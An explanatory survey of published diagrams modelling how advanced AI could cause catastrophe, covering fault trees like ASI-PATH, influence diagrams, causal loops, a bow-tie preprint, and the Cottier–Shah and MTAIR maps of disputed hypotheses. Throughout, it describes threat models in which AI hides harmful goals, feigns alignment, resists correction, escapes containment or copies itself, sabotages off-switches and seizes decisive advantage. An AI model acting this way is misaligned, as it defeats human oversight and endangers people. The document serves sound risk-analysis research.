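# Published diagrams of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe or human disempowerment

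## What these diagrams are and how to read them

Since about 2016, researchers have drawn diagrams of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe or leave people with little say over their own future. Each diagram consists of nodes, usually boxes or ovals, joined by lines or arrows. Some start from a disaster and work back to its causes. Others show the questions on which experts disagree, or the pressures that AI companies, markets, governments and the public put on one another. The diagrams look similar, but an arrow can mean something different in each one.

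People draw diagrams of AI risk because the written arguments are hard to keep track of. A case for catastrophe may rest on claims about computer hardware, machine learning, corporate competition and military strategy, and each claim depends on others. For instance, whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own affects whether they would try to redesign themselves, which affects how suddenly their abilities could grow and how much warning anyone would get. Two people can argue about whether engineers could switch off a dangerous system without noticing that one assumes a jump in ability over a weekend and the other a climb over ten years. Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, complained that the debate lacked an analysis of the reasons for favouring one argument over another, and they drew a diagram to help supply it. Their work led to a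 larger project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), where "transformative" AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), is meant to gather scattered debates into one coherent presentation.

A second motive comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes that study as an inspiration but warns that such methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. The European Union's Code of Practice nonetheless asks developers of the most advanced models to model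 systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, without defining the phrase. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which judges how likely and how severe the harm would be. Most published diagrams of AI catastrophe cover only scenario building.

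### Five kinds of diagram

A fault tree has an unwanted outcome at the top, called the "top event", and the conditions that would produce it below. Each node is an event or condition that either holds or does not. Lines connect the nodes through logic gates. An AND gate requires all the nodes directly below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. Each line represents a causal claim; *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes the lower node as "at fault" for the upper one. For example, "an AI with harmful goals runs out of control" might require both "the AI has harmful goals" AND "shutdown fails", where shutdown fails if nobody notices the problem OR the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

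Even without numbers, that tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of conditions that suffice for the top event: harmful goals plus a failure to notice, and harmful goals plus escape. A safeguard that blocks only one of them leaves the other open. With numbers the tree gives a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of harmful goals is 20 per cent, of nobody noticing 30 per cent and of escape 10 per cent, and that the three are independent. Shutdown then fails with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37, and the top event has probability 0.2 × 0.37, or about 7 per cent. (Engineers also use event trees, which run the other way, from an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard.)

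That calculation relies heavily on the assumption of independence, which may not hold because an AI with harmful goals might have reason to hide them. If such systems went unnoticed 80 per cent of the time, the answer would rise to about 16 per cent.

An influence diagram can represent this kind of dependence. Its nodes are uncertain quantities or decisions, and an arrow from one to another means that the first bears on the probability or value of the second. The first need not cause the second. For example, a test result bears on the probability that an AI has harmful goals, but it doesn't cause the AI to have them. An arrow might run from a company's decision to test for longer to the chance of spotting harmful goals, and another from there to the chance of catastrophe. An analyst can use the completed diagram to compute the probability of the outcome under each decision.

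An influence diagram with no decision nodes is a Bayesian network, and analysts can also use either kind to reason backwards from evidence. For example, if the earlier 20 per cent chance of harmful goals still holds, and four in five systems with such goals pass the test, as do all systems without them, then a pass lowers the chance of harmful goals only to about 17 per cent. This flexibility requires many estimates. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing into it needs 32, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts among the method's main limits. Influence diagrams are also directed acyclic graphs, which means that every arrow points one way and no path leads back to its starting node.

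In a map of disputed hypotheses, the nodes are questions or claims on which informed people disagree, along with the scenarios and research programmes that depend on the answers. The arrows have a looser meaning than in the other kinds of diagram. Cottier and Shah describe theirs as "flows of evidence or soft relations" and warn readers not to take them for logical implications. For example, one arrow might lead from expecting a sudden leap in AI abilities to demanding near-proof of safety before launch, and another from expecting slow growth to fixing problems as they appear. Readers can't compute anything from such a map until someone adds probabilities, but they can use it to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change what a person concludes about the larger dispute.

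The causal loop diagram comes from system dynamics, the study of how systems change through feedback. Its nodes are variables that can rise or fall. An arrow with a plus sign means that an increase in the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the second lower. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) explains that the format is meant to capture feedback, which a directed acyclic graph cannot do. A closed path that amplifies a change is a reinforcing loop, as when better AI earns revenue that pays for still better AI. A closed path that counteracts a change is a balancing loop, as when accidents with AI bring regulation that slows development. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) gives periodic audits as another balancing loop in AI governance.

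A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (or none) and balancing if it has an odd number. The signs alone don't show which of two competing loops will dominate, or when. Causal maps, a broader family of cause-and-effect drawings, have the same limit. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends them to AI developers for exploring competition between firms, but notes that they give no likelihoods.

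A modeller needs a stock-and-flow model to find out which loop dominates. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, like water in a bath, and flows are the rates that fill or drain them. Some arrows show the flows themselves, and others show what sets their rates. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) calls this a more formal treatment of the same causal structure, one that includes delays. At each time step, a computer adds what flowed into a stock and subtracts what flowed out, then plots the results as a curve. In an invented example, a stock of AI capability grows by 10 per cent a month, and a stock of regulation starts to fill only a year after the first serious accident. Capability more than triples in that year. The model can produce an equally smooth curve when all its figures are guesses.

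### The terms the mapmakers use

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is MTAIR's term for machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or can learn it quickly by human standards. The machines may meet this standard individually or together, so a large collection of specialised programs could count. The project's team preferred the term to the more common "artificial general intelligence" because many people think that phrase carries assumptions about what intelligence is. An artificial superintelligence, which appears in the earlier maps, far exceeds humans in all respects.

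Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. The two properties are separate, and people can repair a misaligned system if it is corrigible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states, which here are aligned to the degree that they give people what they want.

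A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead large enough for one project or coalition to overcome all opposition. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition, as Barrett and Baum quote it, includes the phrase "complete world domination". Many of these diagrams place a DSA just before the final outcome.

The usual term for the final outcome is "existential catastrophe." *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risk as the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a permanent dystopia.

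Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It does not require AI systems to plot against humans or suddenly become much more capable. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered once they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A critic's paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a related path, which she calls accumulative, where many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. She contrasts it with the decisive path, a single abrupt disaster. Gradual disempowerment does not require a collapse, and the economy might be booming when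 it is complete.

### The main published maps

Few of the main maps include probabilities, but MTAIR's software demonstration does. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, it used an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as its "inside view", an estimate built up from the steps of one particular scenario. Meyer has since built a system that extracts probabilistic models from written arguments, described in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). The table also includes a 2021 map by Cremer and Whittlestone, which stops at the arrival of transformative AI.

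| Year | Authors | Kind of diagram | End state | Numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Barrett and Baum | Fault tree with influence diagrams | Catastrophe caused by a superintelligence with a DSA | No, only yes-or-no variables |
| 2019 | Cottier and Shah | Map of disputed hypotheses | Several, including an incorrigible superintelligence and slowly accumulating failure | No |
| 2021 | Cremer and Whittlestone | Causal map | Transformative AI | No |
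| 2021 | MTAIR demonstration, after Carlsmith (*Context and Theoretical Foundations*) | Influence diagram | Existential catastrophe | Yes |
| 2022 | MTAIR team (*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*) | Map of disputed hypotheses in the form of an influence diagram | Takeover by misaligned HLMI, or gradual loss of control | Can take probabilities |
| 2022 | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Graph of causal pathways | Existential catastrophe from several sources, AI among them | No |
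| 2024 | Kasirzadeh | Schematic curves of two pathways | Abrupt catastrophe, or slow weakening followed by collapse | No |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Feedback loops, set out in prose | Permanent human disempowerment | No |
| 2025 | Meyer | Bayesian networks | Depends on the argument | Yes |

Before comparing two diagrams, a reader needs to check which end states each one counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control of the future to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they note that others may contest this. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A world in which machines ran everything and treated people kindly would therefore be a catastrophe on Kulveit and colleagues' diagram but not on Barrett and Baum's, so a reader could infer very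 little about one diagram from a probability on the other.

### Three tests for a map

A diagram should show something that was hard to see in the prose, such as a combination of failures that no safeguard covers or the exact question on which two camps disagree. Even a well-drawn diagram adds little if it only shows what everyone already knew.

A reader can ask what a diagram leaves out. Every diagram leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is not in itself a fault. A deliberate simplification is one that the mapmaker chose for a reason and, ideally, disclosed. Cottier and Shah skipped premises they considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, and said so. When a reader of their post suggested another arrow, the reply was that the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Readers may disagree with that choice, but the diagram does not mislead anyone who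 has read the caveats.

A diagram is wrong if it makes a false claim, such as showing an AND gate where either condition would have been enough, an arrow that points the wrong way, or a fixed quantity that actually changes. A simplification can also amount to an error, as the fault tree with the hidden goals showed. Treating its three conditions as independent is a standard convenience that an analyst might declare, yet it more than halved the answer. Declaring a simplification is therefore not enough to justify it. The diagram must also give roughly the same answer to the question it was drawn for when the missing piece is put back.

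Later events can reveal a path that a diagram left out more easily than they can discredit one it includes. If a serious incident follows a path that the diagram has no node for, the omission is clear, and the remaining question is whether that path was within the diagram's stated scope. If a path on the diagram has not yet occurred, that is much weaker evidence against the diagram, because most of these diagrams give no dates and few give probabilities.

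## Maps that draw catastrophe as a branching chain of events

The best reason to draw an AI catastrophe as a branching chain is that it can show which conditions every route needs. Preventing any one of those conditions prevents the catastrophe, whichever route events would have taken. Where an AND gate joins several conditions, halving the chance of any one of them (given the others) halves the chance of the outcome, so a government with a limited budget should work on whichever costs least to halve. Under an OR gate, blocking a single route is worthwhile only if that route accounts for much of the risk or if the same measure covers the others too.

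Analysts can also use a chain to decide what to measure. AI developers publish many test scores for their models' capabilities, but Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is only a source of risk. Analysts can infer little about harm from a high score on a hacking test until they have specified the attacker, the target and the defences between them. With those steps written down, they know which probabilities to ask experts to estimate, and under what assumptions.

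### ASI-PATH, gate by gate

Barrett and Baum's Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH), published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, is the earliest of the main maps and the most thorough example of this type. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates a more intelligent AI, which creates a still more intelligent one, and so on. The first AI in the series is called the "seed AI", and the increase in intelligence that follows is called the "takeoff".

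The top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which must both gain a decisive strategic advantage and act unsafely. It can gain that advantage only if a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, people build a seed AI, and containment fails. It acts unsafely only if human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. All six conditions must hold, so on this map, reliably preventing any one of them would be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

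| Event | What produces it | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Decisive strategic advantage; unsafe actions | AND |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Takeoff is possible; seed AI exists; containment fails | AND |
| Unsafe actions | Human attempts at safe goals fail; AI does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it | AND |
| Seed AI exists | New design; whole brain emulation; other | OR |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning; translation; simulation | AND |
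| Containment fails | Takeoff limits fail; superintelligence containment fails | AND (the text wavers) |
| Takeoff limits fail | Limits on a fast takeoff fail; limits on a slow one fail | OR |
| Superintelligence containment fails | Developers use none; AI escapes | OR |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | Measures before takeoff fail; measures during takeoff fail | "AND/OR?" |

Several of the six conditions were already in dispute when the paper appeared. Some writers thought it far from certain that people could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Others had argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, since an AI built to play chess might hoard the world's resources to play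 better. Bostrom thought it would be impossible to deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who agrees can cross out the deterrence condition, because a condition that always holds doesn't affect an AND gate's output.

The tree includes many ways to arrive at a seed AI. Engineers might design one with roughly human ability in every respect, or a specialist that is poor at most things but excellent at programming and AI research. They might also build a "neuromorphic" system that copies part of the brain's workings, or emulate a whole brain in software, which would mean scanning it in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital representation and running the result. Several boxes marked "other" keep the tree formally complete, but nobody can design a safeguard for an unspecified possibility.

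Barrett and Baum define containment as any restriction that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Limits might prevent the takeoff, whether it is "hard" (too fast for people to intervene) or "soft" (slow enough that they can). If those limits fail, a barrier might still confine the resulting superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits "or" the barrier fails, then restate this with "and". Only "and" fits their definition, because a superintelligence that remains confined has no decisive advantage, even if the takeoff limits failed.

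Whether the gate is AND or OR greatly changes the calculated probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a seed AI exists and that it has a 20 per cent chance of breaking through the limits by a hard takeoff and a 30 per cent chance of doing so by a soft one. A takeoff can't be both, so the limits fail 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that developers use no containment for the superintelligence in 20 per cent of cases, and that it escapes in 40 per cent of the cases where they do. The second barrier then fails with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.52. With an AND gate, containment as a whole fails 26 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.52). With an OR gate, it fails 76 per cent of the time.

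The same figures can help to compare remedies. If better confinement halved the escape rate, containment would fail 18 per cent of the time. If people with enhanced abilities could keep up with an AI well enough to halve the chance of a runaway soft takeoff, the result would again be about 18 per cent. A rule that cut the share of projects without containment from 20 to 5 per cent would achieve less, leaving the total at about 21 per cent. (All this treats escape as equally likely after a hard or a soft takeoff, which is probably too generous.)

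The branch on safe goals is the least settled, and Barrett and Baum draw it twice. The first version has a box for each of two schools of thought and a third for any other approach. One school wants developers to prove mathematically before launch that an AI's goals will be safe, and the other wants people to train the AI towards safe goals as it grows. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, because the theory is wrong, because of a coding or hardware error, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each kind of failure can come before or during takeoff, which makes 30 boxes at the bottom.

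The second version lists safety measures instead. Four of them go into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and a catch-all. The paper joins them with its most unusual symbol, a gate marked "AND/OR?", because nobody knew whether any one measure would be enough or all four were needed. If each measure independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing (again an invented figure), the chance of failure is less than 1 per cent when any one is enough and 76 per cent when all four are needed. The paper suggests giving each possibility a probability, but an even split would produce an answer of about 38 per cent, far from the correct figure in either case. I think this gate is the most useful part of the diagram, because it shows that research into how the measures combine could matter more than making any one of them slightly more reliable.

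Five interventions appear as decision nodes, with arrows to the boxes they might affect:

- Review boards could discourage risky seed AI projects, and could require developers to use containment.
- Support for safety research bears on all 30 boxes in the first drawing of the goals branch.
- Human enhancement acts on soft takeoffs only, since even enhanced humans could not keep up with a hard one.
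- AI confinement, such as a system that can only answer questions, makes escape harder.
- AI enforcement, in which some AIs restrain others, also makes escape harder.

Each box gets its own arrow because the effects may differ. Review boards might work well against neuromorphic AI, which could need large dedicated projects, but poorly against an AI that emerged from existing networks. Some interventions could also do harm. Enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves. The list of adversaries who could corrupt an AI's goals includes other AIs engaged in enforcement, but the diagram has no arrow for that side effect. Barrett and Baum say they chose their arrows as illustrations and left others out.

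### What the focus on self-improvement hides

Barrett and Baum covered only scenarios involving recursive self-improvement, which they wrote had attracted enough scholarly and popular attention to deserve its own treatment. They accepted that AI could do great harm in other ways. A low probability at the top of their tree would therefore mean only that this route is unlikely.

Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a simpler tree in their companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*. It has an OR gate that ASI-PATH lacks, because people can either create a superintelligence directly or build a seed AI that becomes one by improving itself. Someone convinced that self-improvement would soon stall would get a probability near zero from ASI-PATH, but the companion tree would still include the direct route.

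Self-improvement may also be a poor fit for a yes-or-no box. If people and AI systems at a company shared the research for ten years, with the AI doing a little more each year, it would be hard to say when the company created a seed AI. ASI-PATH allows for slow takeoffs with plenty of human involvement, but these begin after the seed AI exists, and the review boards are supposed to act before then. If there's no clear starting point, a board could approve every step toward a seed AI.

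In both trees, every path to catastrophe requires a superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. This excludes the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, as well as attacks by people using less capable AI. John Sotos argued in 2021 that resources should go first to peripheral systems and "savant" software rather than to hypothetical superintelligence. ASI-PATH cannot be used to settle that dispute because it maps only the superintelligence scenario.

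Timing is also missing, and it affects two of the six conditions in opposite ways. An early seed AI would run on slower hardware, which might make the takeoff easier to contain, but it would also leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum describe the problem as a race to have safety measures ready before superintelligence arrives. They suggest adding event trees with dates, and sketch one that gives a separate probability to a breakthrough in each year from 2015 to 2100. Adding these trees would account for timing but require many more estimates.

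ASI-PATH's creators called it version 1.0, described the goals branch as exploratory, and conceded that the model is wrong, as all models are. They left the probabilities to later work. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added probabilities to a version of ASI-PATH to model a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two differed on whether humans could evaluate an AI's values, whether humans could give it desirable ones, and whether it might develop them by itself. The estimated risk depended heavily on which expert's views were used. Tighter confinement was not always better, because the best level depended on the balance between the first two points, a practical result that would be hard to get from the drawing alone.

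### From hazard to harm in six pathways

ASI-PATH stops at "catastrophe" without describing how it happens. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries to describe this, and covers more kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, a flowchart runs from a hazard (the potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences.

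Before drawing the flowcharts, Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions:

- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause harm.
- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- *Entity*: whether humans, AI or both are responsible.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent or several are involved.
- *Linearity*: whether the causes follow one another in a line or interact through feedback and cascades.
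- *Reach*: whether the harm spreads to outsiders.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

The dimensions are meant to suggest remedies that work against a whole class of risks. Checking customers' identities, for example, may help against any intentional misuse, whether the customer wants a virus or a cyberattack.

The pathway for sudden loss of control starts with the hazard, a superintelligent AI, which its makers develop and deploy. The AI is misaligned and able to carry out long plans, so it designs biological weapons and builds drones, causing human extinction. Chin takes these steps from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and calls it fiction. Almost all the remedies come at the start of the chain. Developers should halt when their models approach dangerous levels of automated research, because few defences would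 work against a superintelligence that had started to act.

Gradual loss of control, by contrast, calls for intervention later in the chain. It begins with AI that is good at many kinds of work. Businesses adopt it widely, and people lose their paid jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. Intervening at the start is difficult because almost everyone wants capable AI, so Chin places the remedies in how society adopts the technology and provides for people without wages. A map that covered only the AI developer would omit these remedies.

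These sketches are useful, but they have no AND or OR gates. The extinction pathway shows one way for things to go wrong and does not list the conditions that any such disaster would need, so it doesn't show what else the AI might try if the drones were blocked. Chin acknowledges that each pathway covers only one scenario, that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that there are no probabilities. The paper also classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, with many agents and feedback between them, but draws it as a flowchart from hazard to harm that leaves out the feedback. Its historical comparison is the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to erase almost $1 trillion from US share values before prices rebounded, all within half an hour.

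### A bow-tie with probabilities

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree. Threats on the left lead to a central unwanted event, and its possible consequences spread out on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the threats and the event, and mitigative barriers stand between the event and its consequences. Touzet and colleagues give an example for loss of control over an AI agent. Its preventive barriers include limits on computing power, and its mitigative barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown.

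A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer-reviewed, quantifies a larger bow-tie. The central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Six threats lead to it: recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals), loss of corrigibility, sabotaged off-switches and malicious misuse. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers, 17 in all. The six consequences range from infrastructure collapse to a single box for human marginalisation, disempowerment and extinction.

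The authors calculate the risk from each threat by multiplying the chance that it arises by the chance that each of its barriers fails. For instance, they give recursive self-improvement a 15 per cent chance of arising, containment a 60 per cent chance of failing, limits on computing 40 per cent and alignment techniques 45 per cent, which leaves a risk of 1.6 per cent. The six risks add up to about 12 per cent. Because every input is uncertain, the authors give each one a low, a most likely and a high value, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input and calculates the total 1,000 times. The median total is 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fall between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

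That range is much too narrow given how little anyone knows about the year 2070. The simulation draws each input separately, so a pessimistic draw for one tends to cancel an optimistic draw for another. But if the experts are too optimistic about one barrier, they may well be too optimistic about the rest. The total is about 4 per cent with every input at its published low value and about 30 per cent with every input at its high value. The paper's own sensitivity test, which varies only the six threats' starting probabilities, gives a range of 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. The paper assumes that the barriers are independent and warns that linked failures could make the true risk higher.

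The inputs come from surveys, books and reports, including Carlsmith's argument and Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI. For 11 of the 17 preventive barriers, according to the notes, no direct quotation supports the figure and the authors inferred it. Part of the evidence on containment comes from role-playing experiments in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The authors built their result from many of the same expert estimates they compare it with, so the agreement they find reassuring was almost inevitable.

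The right-hand side contains a plainer mistake. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale, describes it as the severity *if* control is lost, and concludes that mitigation would be effective in most scenarios. But the formula already includes the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central values come to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the method adds up six consequences. The score is low mainly because it counts the chance that control is never lost, so it isn't evidence that anyone could limit the damage afterwards.

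The ranking of safeguards should be read with similar care. Alignment techniques rank above governance, off-switches and access controls, with a swing of about 10.5 per cent of the total risk in either direction. But every preventive barrier has the same margin of ten percentage points either way, so a safeguard's rank depends heavily on how many threats it guards against. Alignment techniques guard against three. So do limits on computing power, which were left out of the test but would have ranked slightly higher on the published figures, at about 11.5 per cent. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for a minister choosing between the two.

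The preprint's bow-tie also differs from ASI-PATH in how it combines causes. Barrett and Baum treat self-improvement, unsafe goals and failed containment as conditions that must all occur. In the bow-tie, self-improvement, deceptive alignment and sabotaged off-switches are separate threats, and the authors add their probabilities as if the threats could not overlap. But a sabotaged off-switch does harm only if someone needs to use it. If catastrophe also requires the AI to have dangerous goals, the sabotage should be joined to those goals by an AND gate, and its 2.2 percentage points should not be added to the total unadjusted.

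## Maps that draw what researchers disagree about

Drawing a fault tree means choosing between disputed views. Barrett and Baum's fault tree and the bow-tie diagram, for example, each reflect one view of how self-improvement combines with other causes. Such choices do little harm when engineers agree on how a machine works. But when experts expect different futures, a single tree shows only its author's view, and an average of several trees may match no one's. A map of disputed hypotheses shows which questions experts disagree on, so that people can work on them.

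Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and another at 3 per cent. Their average of 16.5 per cent doesn't help anyone decide what to study. But suppose both accept that the chance would be 36 per cent if the first human-level AI pursued goals of its own, and 1 per cent if it didn't. The first researcher must then think such an AI about 83 per cent likely and the second about 6 per cent, and this is their only disagreement. Since they already agree on how dangerous such an AI would be, more argument about that wouldn't bring them together, but evidence about what kind of AI companies will build could.

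### Cottier and Shah's diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* includes a diagram from August 2019 and explains 15 disputed questions in the accompanying text. Seven concern the kind of AI that people will build, three concern how suddenly its abilities will grow, and three concern whether people could notice and correct mistakes. The other two are whether today's machine learning can reach human-level AI and whether making it safe requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" connect the questions to scenarios and to approaches to safety research, sometimes with a short reason. "Defer" is for readers who think a question is too confused to answer yet.

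The longest line of disagreement runs through the question "Agentive AGI?", meaning whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal. AGI here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. The main alternative to a single agent is "comprehensive AI services", the researcher Eric Drexler's name for a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do everything an AGI could.

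Part of the answer depends on whether a set of separate modules outperforms one integrated system with the same resources. Modules gain from specialising but lose from having to share information and supervise one another. The human economy seems to be evidence for modules, since people can learn almost anything yet mostly specialise. Cottier and Shah note, though, that this may only reflect the limited size of the brain. The success of systems trained end to end, on a whole task at once, is evidence for integration.

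Someone who expects AI services to come first could still expect agents later. Companies might find agents more efficient or easier to think about, or might want to build something human-like. An agent could also appear by accident. Training is a search for a system that scores well, and it may produce a system that runs its own search, with a different goal. Researchers call such a system a "mesa-optimiser". The usual precedent is natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced humans, who often pursue pleasure even when that means having fewer children.

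Those who answer yes to "Agentive AGI?" tend to worry about a superintelligence that resists correction. They want something close to mathematical proof of safety before launch, because they expect the system to get around any weaker safeguard. It might also behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which would make its failure very hard to foresee. Those who answer no can more easily accept fixing problems as they appear, although the diagram also includes a "creeping failure" in which small problems build up because the economic gains from each new use of AI outweigh them. Two people arguing about whether to demand proof may therefore disagree about whether AGI will be agentive, a question Cottier and Shah call a strong crux.

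They included only ideas that they found plausible and that bore closely on AI systems working against humans. They also left out four premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers:

- *Orthogonality*: a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.
- *Complexity of value*: nobody can write down what people want in a few simple rules.
- *Goodhart's Curse*: a powerful system that maximises an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to exploit its imperfections.
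- *A catastrophe-sensitive context*: people will use AI where mistakes could be disastrous.

People outside that community dispute some of these premises. A reader who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative rejects the first premise, and the map has no box for that view. The map is therefore a much better guide to where people who already worry about AI disagree with one another than to where they disagree with everyone else.

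Readers of the post pointed out other omissions. One noted that the diagram covers only accidents, leaving out deliberate misuse and the ways AI might make nuclear war more likely. The reply was that the literature on those dangers was probably still too small to map. The same reader proposed adding, as a crux, whether AI developers will be careful without being forced to. Shah had argued that they probably would be, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, but many people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, feared that developers would patch over problems. The reply accepted this as a "real crux". Another comment noted that the map has no box for when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it soon might give up on proofs, which could take too long, and work on making current methods safer.

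Another reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to humans being economically outcompeted. The reply offered only a reconstructed reason, because nobody had written down the original and several months had passed. In a map of soft relations, an arrow without a recorded reason is worth little, since readers can't tell whether it reflects a considered judgement or a mistake.

### From a drawing to a model

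Cottier then joined MTAIR, a larger team project to turn the drawing into software. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, and 13 others are listed as members. The project began as "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which is best known for defence and space research. Members from outside the laboratory worked as volunteers at first, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, later supported the work.

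The first of eight online posts appeared in August 2021. Different members drafted different parts, using a literature review, their own understanding and comments from outside researchers, and Eth worked on fitting the parts together. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series' index page, describes readers' feedback on the posts as a form of "elicitation", the technical term for systematically gathering experts' judgements. The summary report followed in June 2022.

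The team planned two phases. In the first, it would map the hypotheses, the disputes and the links between them. In the second, it would add data and experts' probabilities, which users could replace with their own. It would also run simulations to estimate, for example, the chance of transformative AI by a given date or the chance that a particular safety strategy would work. A funder could then see how the value of that strategy changed if computer hardware improved faster than expected. When the posts began, the team was still working on the first phase, and the second was mostly still a plan.

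The team used Analytica, a commercial program for building influence diagrams, in both phases. In a forum thread, *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting*, a project member gave the reasons: there were few good alternatives, the member already knew the program, and its maker was willing to help. The member also said the team hadn't built one large Bayesian network because it would need a great many estimates, especially if its nodes had more than two levels. The modeller would also have to assume which nodes were independent of one another, and redo large parts of the network if one of those assumptions was wrong.

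Analytica let the team link nodes with formulas, store several experts' views side by side and leave parts undefined until later, but they lost most of a Bayesian network's ability to reason backwards from evidence. If a test found hidden goals in a new AI, a Bayesian network could revise the probabilities of the upstream nodes, but an Analytica model could do so only if someone had built in a path for it. Editing the full model also required an expensive licence, which was awkward for a project that wanted outsiders to try their own assumptions. The free version did let them view the model and change small pieces.

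Most boxes at the top level are "modules" that open into diagrams of their own. The inputs, on the left, are hardware, AI research, neuroscience, the race to build HLMI, and analogies such as human evolution. The middle covers the routes to HLMI, the speed of its later progress and the risk of mesa-optimisers, and safety research agendas run along the top. The lower right shows two failures. "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" involves a single system or a coalition gaining a decisive strategic advantage, while "Loss of Control" includes slower failures in which nobody gains one. The new map gives far more space than the 2019 drawing to how and when HLMI might arrive, which partly answers the complaint about timing.

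### What an MTAIR arrow means

As in other influence diagrams, an arrow in MTAIR shows the direction of inference. The team stressed that the model is "not a causal model per se", although some arrows represent causal links.

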